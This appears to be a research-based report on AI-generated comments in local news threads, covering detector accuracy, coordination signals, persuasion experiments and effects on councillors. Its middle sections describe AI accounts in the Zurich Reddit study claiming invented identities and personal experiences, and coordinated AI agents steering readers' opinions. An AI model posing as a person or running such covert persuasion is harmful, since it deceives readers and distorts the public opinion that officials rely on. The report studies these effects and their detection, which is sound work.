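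A Korean test from October 2026 shows how poorly a detector can perform on other kinds of writing. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested XDAC's detector on essays, paper abstracts and newspaper editorials, after removing giveaways such as differences in length and punctuation. Its average F1 score, calculated slightly differently, was 63.3 percent. When they allowed false positives on only 1 percent of human texts, it caught none of the machine-written ones, probably because it gave its highest scores to some of the human texts.

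This suggests that much of XDAC's success depends on the habits of Korean commenters and of the models its designers used. It doesn't refute the 98.5 percent figure, because XDAC's designers never intended it for editorials, and Kim and Lee had deliberately removed some of the cues it relies on. Kim and Lee's own detector did much better, but at the same 1 percent limit it caught only a third of the machine-written texts on average. It was especially weak on human texts that a model had revised.

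### Two thousand comments on a local site

Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 monthly comments on the local news site described earlier are synthetic, and that a detector catches 90 percent of synthetic comments with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It flags 18 synthetic comments and misses two. It also flags 1 percent of the 1,980 human comments, or about 20. A moderator who removed everything it flagged would delete slightly more genuine comments than fake ones.

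In general, if a share *p* of comments is synthetic, the share of flagged comments that really are synthetic is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The next table applies this to some of the error rates above. The row for fine-tuned tweets assumes that the detector is wrong equally often on human and machine-written text.

| Detector and test | Synthetic comments flagged, of 20 | Human comments flagged, of 1,980 | Share of flags that are right |
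|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 90% caught, 1% false positives | 18 | 20 | 48% |
| XDAC on Korean comments | 20 | 51 | 28% |
| NormDetect on longer web texts | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| Binoculars on 50-token passages | 4 | 99 | 4% |
| Best detector on fine-tuned tweets | 14 | 562 | 2% |

The third row looks the most practical. Cui and colleagues argue that a platform needs a very low false-positive rate because every false flag affects a real writer. They set theirs at 0.1 percent and accepted that the detector would catch only 55.5 percent of machine text. But the texts in their tests were typically hundreds of tokens long, and no detector has been shown to do as well on ordinary local comments in English.

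Detection works much better when it is used on a thread that somebody already suspects. In the thread with 20 human comments and 10 synthetic ones, the example detector would flag nine synthetic comments and, most of the time, no human ones. Its error rates would be the same, but about 98 percent of its flags would be right. A moderator who notices ten unfamiliar names under a story about a bus lane would therefore learn more by testing that thread than by screening every comment on the site.

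Moderators can also use flags to choose which comments to check. Spending ten minutes on each of the 38 flagged comments would take a little over six hours and cost about $160 at the earlier wage of $25 an hour. Checking all 2,000 would take 333 hours. The site would still have to decide what to do about commenters when it couldn't determine whether they were synthetic.

Some comments correctly flagged as AI-written would also come from real residents. Suppose another 40 of the month's comments come from residents who used a chatbot to improve their wording, and the detector catches 90 percent of these too. It would now flag 36 AI-assisted comments, 18 synthetic ones and about 19 that people wrote unaided. Only about a quarter of the flagged comments would come from synthetic participants. Detectors may catch less than 90 percent of lightly edited comments, but a comment's text still can't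 show whether a real person chose to send it.

The errors also fall unevenly on residents. Janga and Zhan note that detectors are known to flag the writing of non-native speakers as machine-generated, and they advise against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone. If a site used one to remove comments, recent immigrants could be silenced more often than anyone else.

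### Signals from groups of accounts

Comments that look human one at a time may look odd as a group. Before language models, the easiest sign to spot was repeated wording. Lim's *Captured Abnormal Comments Will Be Reported to the Central Election Commission* describes Kraken, software that South Korea's People Power Party used to look for manipulation in 2021. The party said it had found comments against its presidential candidate, posted from several accounts, that were identical except for details such as emoticons. The party was not neutral, but anyone could verify copied text. A language model removes this clue by wording each comment differently.

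Synthetic comments may be subtly less varied than real ones. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, had 35 language models write comments on YouTube videos and compared them with real comments from 2018 and 2019. Comments from a single model tended to repeat the same themes and miss many that people raised. Using several models and assigning each a different aspect of the video narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers were studying diversity, not building a detector, and their real comments came from videos with large audiences. A thread with ten synthetic comments might not contain enough text for the difference to show.

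Other methods combine several signs of coordination. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) scored 353,223 messages from Telegram channels and Reddit communities on how varied their vocabulary was, whether they came in bursts, whether they repeated the same rhetoric, and how similar their meanings were. No single sign was enough. One pro-Russian channel scored high for similar meanings but had the lowest combined score, partly because its messages were in Russian and shared few phrases with those in the English-language channels.

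These signs do not show that AI wrote anything, and the two researchers don't claim they do. The signs can also have innocent causes, since a channel with one editor will naturally repeat itself and people post in bursts when news breaks.

#### Twenty years of Korean comments

The largest study of suspicious accounts in news comments also comes from South Korea. *Cross-National Information Attacks* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) began with 70 Naver accounts that a national security institute had publicly identified as foreign-linked. They had posted an average of 5,091 comments each. The researchers, from KAIST and a German institute, then collected comments from accounts that followed or were followed by these 70, and from everyone who had commented on the same articles. The resulting dataset contains 112 million comments posted by about four million accounts between 2006 and 2025.

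One classifier examined each comment for signs of foreign origin, moral condemnation or praise, and the country it was about. A second classifier judged whole accounts on 24 features. Fourteen were averages of the first classifier's results. The other ten described behaviour, such as how often the account repeated itself, how long it had been active, how many likes it received and whether it followed any of the known accounts. Whether an account followed known accounts was the most informative feature, and how often it repeated itself was the second most informative.

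The method flagged 23,998 accounts, or 0.59 percent. As a check, the researchers compared users' daily activity with that of the 70 known accounts. The correlation was 0.81 for the flagged accounts and 0.65 for other users. This suggests that the flagged and known accounts had something in common, though not necessarily an organiser, since people with similar views also react to the same events.

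The number of flagged accounts is an unreliable estimate of how many accounts are synthetic. The researchers tested the account classifier on only 151 users, the 70 known accounts and 81 ordinary ones. Even with no errors on the 81 ordinary users, its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6 percent, and a rate of 0.59 percent would explain all the flags. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers started with 100 ordinary users and kept only those whom all three reviewers had cleared.

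The study looked for foreign-linked trolls, and many of the comments date from long before language models could have written them, so 23,998 is not a count of synthetic participants. The study's main lesson for local sites is that an account's history can be useful even when the text of each comment is not. KAIST says platforms should use the system to support expert reviewers, not to block accounts indiscriminately.

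### Why a small forum has too little data

A town's newspaper has no list of 70 known fake accounts to start from, and most comment sections have no network of followers. The newspaper might also have too few ordinary comments to set a detector's threshold. To establish that a comment scores higher than 99 percent of human comments of similar length, a site needs at least 99 human comments of that length for comparison, or 999 for 99.9 percent. Even with 1,000 for each length, Janga and Zhan found in simulations that a detector set to a false-positive rate of 1 percent could have an actual rate from about 0.4 to 1.8 percent.

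That uncertainty matters a lot when the site wants to count synthetic comments. In the example, the detector flagged 38 of 2,000 comments. If its false-positive rate was 2 percent instead of 1, human comments alone would produce about 40 flags, and there might be no synthetic comments. A site with comments from before ChatGPT could measure the rate more accurately by running the detector on them, but a site that closed its comments and later reopened them may have none from shortly before ChatGPT's release.

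Co-activity, meaning that the same accounts keep appearing in the same places, is also less informative in a town. If 100 regular commenters each chose 10 of the month's 50 stories at random, about 90 of the 4,950 possible pairs would comment on at least five of the same stories. On a national portal with 50,000 stories, such an overlap would almost never happen by chance. Real residents choose stories that interest them, with parents commenting on schools and cyclists on bus lanes, so innocent overlaps would be even more common.

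Timing has the same weakness. Many comments may arrive within minutes of one another because the newspaper has just sent its newsletter, while the organiser of the 500-comment campaign needs to post only about 17 a day and can easily space them out. Shared opinions are no better evidence, because a residents' association can openly ask its members to make the same three points.

On a newspaper's own site, the surest technical clue may still be several supposed neighbours posting from the same internet address, which takes no statistics to spot. But this check would miss an organiser who uses a different connection for each account, and it could wrongly implicate a family or everyone using the library's Wi-Fi.

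### What local knowledge adds

A long-serving moderator knows things that a detector can't get from the text. The moderator may know that a commenter coaches the under-nines, or that the road in the complaint has been closed since spring. None of the experiments on human readers tested this kind of knowledge. The people who did little better than chance at spotting tweets from a fine-tuned model saw isolated posts by strangers, on national and international topics.

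The closest evidence comes from Naver. Kim and colleagues asked reviewers to label comments there. The reviewers agreed almost perfectly on whether a writer seemed to be foreign, but only moderately on which moral emotions a comment expressed. The first judgement was easy because Naver showed the region each person wrote from. The flagged accounts also used far more expressions from the neighbouring country than other users did. Knowing a writer's location can evidently help a lot, but two countries are much easier to tell apart than two towns, and a language model can be told to avoid foreign expressions.

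A rough calculation shows how much a moderator's memory might help. Of the 38 flagged comments, 18 were synthetic and 20 human. Assume the moderator has never heard of 30 percent of the human commenters and 90 percent of the synthetic ones, with the other 10 percent having built up a history. Unfamiliar names would then account for about 16 synthetic comments and six human ones, so a flag on one of them would be right 73 percent of the time, up from 48 percent for all flagged comments. A flag on a familiar name would be right only 11 percent of the time, and the moderator could reasonably leave most of those comments alone.

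The percentages are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the detector and the moderator make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true. Someone who has just moved from another country is likely to be unfamiliar to the moderator and also more likely to be flagged by a detector that handles non-native writing badly. Combining the two signals would then make unfair suspicion more likely, and most of it would fall on newcomers and people who rarely comment.

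A moderator's memory is also little help against a persona that has been commenting for a year, because the name is already familiar. When a comment includes contact details, asking the person named whether they wrote it may be more reliable than any of these methods.

### Is there a count for local outlets in English?

No one appears to have published a count of synthetic comments on English-language local news sites or in neighbourhood groups. The available figures are for large platforms or for things other than comments.

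An earlier study cited in *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) estimated that AI had generated about 2.5 percent of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024. That estimate covers posts, which start discussions and tend to be longer than the comments below them. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined comments and found that machine-written ones did not increase faster in communities where people seek information than in others. This finding doesn't give the total number of machine-written comments, and the detector could reliably recognise only one model, GPT-4o, in comments.

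Some figures that look like counts of synthetic comments are cut-offs that researchers chose. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), a study of Reddit, labels as "LLM-assisted" the 30 percent of comments that a detector rated least human. The researchers chose 30 percent for convenience, so it is not an estimate of how much of the discussion AI helped to write.

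Companies that sell detection publish much more dramatic numbers. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reports on how Cyabra, a company that looks for online manipulation, analyzed Georgia's race for governor. In some periods, including the week of a debate, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts that Cyabra classified as inauthentic. Hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another.

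This is weak evidence even about X. The figure describes the worst periods, and Cyabra benefits commercially when manipulation looks widespread. The report gives no false-positive rate, so nobody can apply the correction used for the Korean figures. Cyabra did not establish who ran the accounts or whether they were in the United States, and an "inauthentic" account may belong to a person who writes every word. Readers cannot use the figure to judge the comments below a story in a Georgia newspaper.

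The best figures for local outlets cover articles rather than comments. Tobitt (2025), in *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*, reports that University of Maryland researchers ran the detector Pangram on 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers. About 9 percent appeared to be at least partly AI-written. According to the University of Maryland's *AI use in newspapers is widespread, uneven and rarely disclosed*, the share was much higher at small local outlets than at national ones.

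A news article contains far more text for a detector to analyze than a comment does, and some kinds of error average out across a collection of 186,000 articles. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* explains that detectors misjudge individual documents, but that patterns of AI writing become visible in very large collections. Comments in a local section are short and relatively few, so a similar count would probably have to combine comments from hundreds of outlets. The result would be a national average, which could be close to zero even if somebody had taken over one town's discussion with synthetic comments.

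## Do synthetic comments change readers' opinions?

Suppose ten synthetic participants posted in the thread about the bus lane and turned a 12 to 8 majority in favour into an 18 to 12 majority against. A resident who reads the thread may be persuaded by an argument in one of the comments, for example that the lane will hold up ambulances. The resident may also conclude that most of the town opposes the lane, and then drift towards that view or stop defending their own. Either can happen without the other. For example, a resident can find all ten comments unconvincing and still conclude that the neighbours are against the lane.

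### Persuasion by argument

Language models argue persuasively about policy. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading models, and found that the models substantially influenced the participants' opinions. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a larger experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK debated 707 political issues with 19 models.

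Participants in both experiments talked with a chatbot, whereas a comment under a news story is usually a few lines that the reader did not ask for. Hackenburg's team found that back-and-forth dialogue was considerably more persuasive than a static argument, so a comment probably changes opinions less than the chatbots in these experiments did. A synthetic participant that answers replies would come closer to a conversation, but only with the few residents who reply to it.

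### The Zurich test on Reddit

In the best-known test on a real forum, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, between November 2024 and March 2025. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, even partly, they award it a "delta".

The researchers described their method and results in a short summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which they later withdrew. Their software randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the models saw only the post. For a personalised reply, they also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. For a "community-aligned" reply, the team used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments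 that had earned deltas. The software drafted 16 replies each time, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The comments typically appeared about 15 minutes after the post.

| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
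| AI, community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human | 3% | 2–3% |

Personal information about the poster made almost no difference. The replies trained to sound like the forum's successful comments did worst, but they also came from a different mix of models, so it is hard to know why. Sounding like a regular member may help an account avoid suspicion more than it helps persuade readers. The researchers reported that no member suggested AI had written the accounts' comments.

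The comparison with humans is weaker than the comparison between the three kinds of AI reply because the researchers randomised only the AI replies. The human figure covers everyone else who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote only a quick line. Each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts, and the median length was 226 words. A fairer comparison is with members who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and the personalised replies did better than about 99 percent of them.

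Missing data are another problem. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded 583 that were later deleted, leaving 478. If the three groups were about the same size, the accounts earned roughly 70 deltas on the remaining posts. Even if none of the excluded posts had produced a delta, the rate across all 1,061 would have been about 6.6 percent, still more than twice the human rate. The exclusions could have exaggerated the difference, but they probably don't explain all of it.

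A delta is also an unusual measure of persuasion. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked others to argue with them, which few readers of a local newspaper have done. A delta shows that the poster conceded something at the time, but not that the change lasted. It also doesn't measure the effect on people who read the thread without commenting, who are the main audience for most local comments. Some members questioned whether the researchers could be sure that the posters were human.

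#### What the accounts wrote

After the experiment became public, Reddit let the forum's moderators release the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts. They used a language model to label the tactics in each comment and had people check samples of the labels.

In 43 percent of the comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a traumatic experience. About 65 percent appealed to personal experience and 75 percent to outside sources such as research or laws. While 93 percent of the comments disagreed with or corrected the poster, 73 percent also conceded a point or acknowledged a reasonable concern. Earlier studies of the same forum found that most human counterarguments contained no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare human and AI comments from the same threads, so some of the difference may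 come from the topics.

The language models had no jobs and no past, so any first-hand experience they described was invented. Readers may therefore have awarded some deltas for false testimony instead of good reasoning. Outsiders can't use the public archive to work out how many, or to recalculate the success rates in the table, because it doesn't show which kind of reply each comment was.

False testimony could be at least as effective in a local thread, where a comment like "My father waited forty minutes for an ambulance on that road" would probably persuade more people than a study of traffic flow. A neighbour could also challenge such testimony more easily.

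#### The objections

The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the forum's members had not agreed to take part. Members objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling of people from their old posts. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed automation. The researchers told the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the members on April 26. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The principal investigator received a formal warning. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, Willison called the comments "unrequested and undisclosed" slop, but acknowledged that the researchers had reviewed them before posting.

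The researchers had a scientific reason for the secrecy. Most earlier experiments used paid participants who knew they were being observed, and people may react differently to comments they come across in ordinary life. But the forum's members bore the burden of secrecy that benefited the researchers and the public. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may need to require researchers to consult the community as well as get individuals' consent.

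After this reaction, few universities are likely to approve a covert test in a neighbourhood group, which might have a few hundred members who know one another. Evidence about local readers will probably have to come from experiments on people who have agreed to take part.

### What the neighbours seem to think

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German political scientist and pollster, developed the best-known theory of how a false impression of public opinion could change a debate. According to her "spiral of silence" theory, people look for signs of which opinions are popular. Those who believe they are in the minority tend to keep quiet because they fear isolation. Their silence makes their opinion look rarer than it is, which discourages others who share it.

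In the bus-lane thread, the 12 real supporters see 18 comments against them. Suppose that nobody changes their mind about the lane, but five of the supporters decide not to comment on the next story about it. The real commenters are then 7 supporters and 8 opponents, so opponents have a majority even if the organiser never posts again.

The spiral can start only if readers take the comments as a sign of what other people think. Zerback and Töpfl (2021) tested this experimentally in *Forged Examples as Disinformation* and found that just a few astroturfing comments could bias readers' perceptions of public opinion in the intended direction. In a companion study, *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) showed pro-Russian astroturfing comments to 2,353 people. They measured participants' own opinions on three issues, and how certain participants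 were of those opinions, over both the short and the long term, and reported persuasive effects.

Zerback and Töpfl also tested three methods of "inoculation", which means preparing people for manipulation before they encounter it. Only the "refutational-same" method, which showed readers a rebuttal of the same arguments that the fake comments would later make, protected their perceptions of public opinion, and only for a short time. A newspaper could probably predict the main arguments against a bus lane, but it would have to keep repeating the rebuttals and might appear to take sides.

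These experiments support the first step of the spiral better than the later ones. Readers who misjudge public opinion may still say what they think, especially under a pseudonym. Any silencing effect may therefore be stronger in a Facebook group where people use their real names than under a newspaper story. The experiments also concerned international politics, where most readers can't directly find out what the public thinks, whereas residents can at least ask their neighbors about a local issue.

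### The experiment on coordinated comments

*Forewarned Is Not Forearmed* (Go, Potter and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how a crowd of synthetic commenters affects a news site's readers. Three of its researchers had also worked on XDAC, the Korean detector. The experiment randomly assigned 1,000 American adults to one of six conditions and had them read news articles on a platform resembling Reddit.

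The study had six conditions, each with about 167 readers. The comments were written by people, by a language model that generated each one independently, or by several AI agents that planned together, divided up roles and managed how visible their comments were. Each kind of comment appeared in two conditions, one of which also displayed "Likely AI-generated" badges based on the verdicts of a detector already in use.

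#### Converting opponents

Coordinated comments were no more persuasive on average than independent AI comments. But they converted a disproportionate number of the readers who had initially disagreed, and they reduced the diversity of readers' opinions by 12 percent.

These results are compatible because the same average change can be spread differently among readers. For example, half of the readers might rate their opposition to a bus lane at 75 out of 100, and the other half at 25.

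| | Opponents of the lane | Supporters of the lane | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 75 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| After independent comments | 78 | 28 | 53 | 50 |
| After coordinated comments | 75 | 31 | 53 | 44 |

In this invented example, both kinds of comments raise the average by three points. The independent comments move everyone equally, while the coordinated ones move only the lane's supporters and so narrow the gap by 12 percent.

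People who already agree with a message have less room to move toward it, so any one-sided set of comments might narrow the gap between supporters and opponents. That can't easily explain the difference between coordinated and independent comments, though, because random assignment should have given both groups of readers a similar mix of supporters and opponents.

An organiser would usually prefer the coordinated result, because bus lane supporters whose views weaken may eventually change sides, or at least become less likely to turn up at a meeting. Hardening the views of people who already oppose the lane doesn't add to their number. A survey of the town's average opinion might not distinguish the two effects.

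Go and colleagues also found that readers' own opinions had moved closer together, so the change went further than manufactured consensus. Some readers may have gone along with the apparent majority without being convinced. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) calls this compliance and distinguishes it from conversion, a genuine change of belief. The study examined both among 127 people who interacted with groups of AI agents. A reader who was only complying might return to their old view after talking to a few friends.

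#### How much could the experiment detect?

The finding that coordination added nothing on average doesn't rule out a modest effect. About 333 people read each kind of comment. By the usual statistical standards, a simple comparison of two groups this size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be between five and six points. An average effect of two points could easily have gone unnoticed, although measuring each reader's opinion before and after can make a test more sensitive.

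Only some of the 333 readers initially disagreed, so the result for that group comes from a smaller sample. It deserves to be taken seriously because coordination would be expected to have this effect, but other researchers should replicate it before anyone relies on the 12 percent figure.

A simulation also suggests that using several accounts instead of one is not automatically more persuasive. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, created forums of 12 AI agents with a balanced range of opinions and had them post for six rounds. In some runs, one hostile account posted arguments for one side. In others, four hostile accounts did. In both cases, each agent saw exactly one hostile post in every round after the first. On a scale from −3 to +3, four accounts moved opinions 0.06 points more than one account did across four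 small models, and 0.04 points less across three larger models. Neither difference was statistically reliable.

The simulation used agents instead of people, so it can't show how a resident would react to four neighbours instead of one. It is useful because it separated the number of accounts from the number of posts that readers saw, two things that normally increase together in a real thread. If ten invented neighbours have more influence than one, it may be largely because they write more comments.

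#### The labels

Readers who saw the "Likely AI-generated" badges found the comments less believable, but the badges did not reliably reduce how much their opinions changed. Go and colleagues conclude that labelling each comment is not enough to counter a coordinated campaign.

This may be less irrational than it looks, because a good point about ambulances is still good if a machine wrote it. A reader might reasonably distrust the writer and accept the argument. But if badges marked all ten synthetic comments in the bus-lane thread, a careful reader would ignore them when counting opinions and see that real residents favoured the lane by 12 to 8. Either the comments persuaded readers mainly through their arguments, or readers did not leave them out of the count. The published averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

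The useful test of the labels is mainly among the two-thirds of participants who read AI comments, because a badge on a human comment would have been a detector error. About half of these participants, or 333 people, saw the badges. This comparison is therefore roughly as sensitive as the one between coordinated and independent comments, and it might have missed a small benefit from the labels.

Labels can also do harm. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing the use of AI made accurate science texts less credible, but did not have the same effect on inaccurate ones. If a resident uses a chatbot to tidy up a true account of flooding on the access road to a proposed estate, even a perfect detector would label the comment, and the label might lead neighbours to doubt the flooding.

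### When residents use AI to write

AI can also shift a discussion when every participant is real. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to turn human-written arguments into posts, or to improve human-written posts, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The researchers used a set of classifiers to score each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit.

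Most of the models pushed the texts in a consistent direction on most topics. When improving posts, one version of Google's Gemma made them more favourable on every topic tested except atheism, where it made them less so. The direction was only moderately related to the opinions the models expressed when asked directly. They expressed a positive view of atheism, for example, but tended to make people's posts about it more negative. Someone who asked a chatbot for its opinion of a bus lane could therefore not be sure which way it would shift the opinion in their comment.

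The researchers then used a mathematical model to estimate what happens when people keep reading one another's edited posts. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and the opinions they see. Let λ be the weight they give to their original view. The AI pulls every post towards an opinion ν, and *m* is the share of the writer's own opinion that survives the edit. If everyone is equally stubborn and listens equally to everyone else, an average opinion that starts at *x* eventually shifts by

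(1 − λ)(1 − *m*)(ν − *x*) / (1 − (1 − λ)*m*)

If *x* is 0.5, ν is 0.8 and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way toward ν (so *m* is 0.9), a single edit moves the average post by 0.03. With λ at 0.3, the average opinion eventually moves by 0.057, almost twice as far. With λ at 0.1, it moves by 0.142, nearly five times as far. The shift is larger at the lower λ because people are more easily influenced by one another's tilted posts, and the AI then tilts their next posts too.

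This version of the model assumes that AI edits everything people read. In the earlier example, residents used a chatbot for 40 of a local site's 2,000 monthly comments. An average tilt of 0.03 in those 40 would move the overall average by only 0.0006. The effect is negligible when a few residents use chatbots on their own, but it could become important if a platform built the same editing button into every comment box. The topics were also national, and the models may have no consistent lean on a local issue such as a road scheme.

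#### More polarised but more polite

Evidence from Reddit suggests that AI may also change the tone of political discussion. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* covers millions of comments posted on the site's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The average change was enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30 percent of their side. Comments also became less hostile, by enough to move a typical comment to about the 20th percentile for toxicity.

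The researchers attribute the polarisation to flattery. Comments that looked AI-assisted were more likely to echo the post they answered. This strengthened agreement between people on the same side and softened disagreement between people on opposite sides, but the first effect was larger. The polarisation was concentrated among less active users, who also showed the strongest signs of using AI. Hostility fell even in comments that appeared human-written, which suggests people may have adapted to the politer tone around them.

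The evidence for a causal effect is weaker than the evidence that the comments changed. The researchers could not observe who used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from features such as length and predictability. They measured political slant by comparing comments with the language of speeches in Congress. Chatbots write more formally than most Reddit users, so a comment edited with one might sound more like a member of Congress even if its author had not become more partisan. The researchers tested other explanations, including the 2022 midterm elections, and found them unlikely.

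A politer and more one-sided thread would be awkward for a local newspaper, whatever caused it. Moderators would have even less reason to step in, while a resident with a minority view might feel unwelcome despite the polite tone. If chatbots do tend to echo the post above them, an invented neighbour who comments first could also draw agreement from real residents who use chatbots to reply.

### Why the effects may be small

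Researchers found no measurable effect from Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, despite its size. The campaign had to compete with everything else Americans were hearing about a presidential election. The finding suggests that counting messages is a poor way to judge a campaign. But it is weaker evidence about a thread with 20 human comments, where a reader is likely to see ten synthetic ones.

People who read comments in an experiment also differ from local residents. Participants are paid or asked to read the comments, whereas many residents read only the story or just the headline. Participants have usually never met the people involved and have no stake in the result. A resident who uses a road every morning has better evidence about its traffic than a comment can offer. Experiments may also measure opinions soon after people read the comments, and the effect can fade.

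Even a real effect might be too small to change a local result. Suppose that 6,000 people vote in a referendum on the bus lane and would approve it by 52 percent to 48, or 3,120 votes to 2,880. More than 120 supporters would have to switch sides to reverse the result. If 2,000 of the voters read the threads containing synthetic comments, the campaign would have to convert over 6 percent of them, or about 12 percent of those who support the lane. None of the experiments on comments shows that a campaign could do this in a real town. If the margin were 20 votes instead of 240, however, 11 converts would be enough.

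We also can't use the persuasion rates from Reddit to estimate how many readers of local comments change their minds. An 18 percent chance of earning a delta does not mean that 18 percent of a comment's readers change sides. The Zurich accounts mostly wrote one long reply to one person who had explained their reasons and asked for a response. An organiser posting 500 short comments in a town could not count on readers paying that kind of attention.

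### What changes when the issue is local

People may be easier to persuade about local issues because they have thought less about them. PsyPost reports that in an experiment on a legalisation measure, support among its proponents dropped considerably after an AI argued against it. The article suggests that AI could be especially powerful in local elections and single-issue campaigns, where voters' views are less tied to their identities. This is a reasonable inference, but the participants talked with an AI rather than reading comments from supposed neighbours. It also applies less to residents who probably have firm opinions already, such as a shopkeeper who will lose the parking space outside their shop to a bus lane.

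Local readers also have fewer other ways to find out what people think. National issues attract opinion polls, but hardly anyone polls a town about a bus lane, and the local paper may not have covered it. Suppose a resident starts by assuming the town is evenly split, and counts each comment as one more neighbour's view. The fewer neighbours' views they already know, the more the thread can move their estimate of local opinion.

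| Neighbours' views already known | Estimated support after the genuine thread | Estimated support with ten synthetic comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 43% | 14 points |
| 100 | 52% | 48% | 4 points |

The ten synthetic comments move the poorly informed resident's estimate more than three times as far, and in both cases estimated support ends up below half. Real residents probably give comments less weight than this, because they know that people with complaints are more likely to write. But a newcomer, or someone who rarely talks to the neighbours, may have little other information.

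The same residents can check their impression more easily than readers of national news can. They may learn from a conversation at the school gate or in a shop that plenty of people like the bus lane. This works only while the lane's supporters are still willing to say so, and a supporter who has just read 18 comments against it may avoid the subject.

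## How do fake comments affect officials and genuine residents?

Thirty emails about a bus lane give a councillor a rough count of who is for and against it. They may also contain reasons or facts that the council's staff missed, such as a school entrance that the lane would block. Finally, they alert the councillor to the electoral risk of a decision, because people who are annoyed enough to write may also vote against the councillor.

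Fake comments do the least damage when they offer reasons and facts, because officials can assess these regardless of who wrote them. For example, an engineer can check whether a lane blocks an entrance. First-hand testimony is the exception, since it is worthless if the witness doesn't exist.

Fake comments distort the count more, but a council can partly correct it by contacting the people named, and the count was never an accurate measure of local opinion. For *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 California cities and matched members of the public who spoke with voter and property records. The speakers were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than registered voters overall. More people spoke when land use or zoning was on the agenda. People who write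 to councils may differ somewhat from those who speak, but they are unlikely to represent the whole town.

Fake comments probably do the most damage to the value of comments as a warning of political backlash, because that value depends on how much effort residents make as well as how many of them comment. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University explain that the effort of writing a letter used to be a strong sign of how much an issue mattered to people. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, made the same point to Planning Magazine, asking how he could know what really matters to the public if AI reduces that effort to zero.

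Suppose 200 residents oppose a bus lane. Twenty of them care enough to spend an hour writing to the council, and the other 180 would write only if it took a minute. If AI cuts the writing time to a minute, the council receives 200 letters instead of 20, although nobody's opinion has changed. The larger number is a better count of opponents, but the councillor can no longer tell which 20 people might organise a campaign. Invented residents make the letters an even less reliable warning of political trouble, because they can't vote.

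Officials can't safely ignore the warning either. According to Planetizen's *What the tsunami of votes against data centers can teach planners*, Americans had started 42 recall efforts against 80 local officials over data centre projects by early October 2026. That November, voters in ten states chose to limit data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. According to the article, a ballot is probably the most verified form of public comment, since each registered voter counts once. But it comes too late to help a councillor judge the public mood before a decision.

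Reporters can spread a false count when they include totals in their stories, as I Love Manchester did with the objectors and supporters of the planned homes in Salford. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* that people rarely observe their community's opinion directly and infer it largely from news coverage, which favours conflict. If a reporter quotes an invented neighbour or repeats an inflated total, the false opinion reaches people who never read the comments, and the newspaper's name makes it more believable.

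### Machine-written letters to state legislators

The main experiment on officials dates from 2020. Kreps and Kriner had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on each of six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They then used these letters to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, to write more. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, alternating between the students' letters and GPT-3's, and compared how often each kind got a reply.

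Legislators answered 17.3 percent of the human letters and 15.4 percent of the machine-written ones, according to Causes. With roughly 16,000 letters of each kind, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so some offices probably noticed something. But an organiser could get the same number of replies by sending about 12 percent more machine-written letters, which costs almost nothing.

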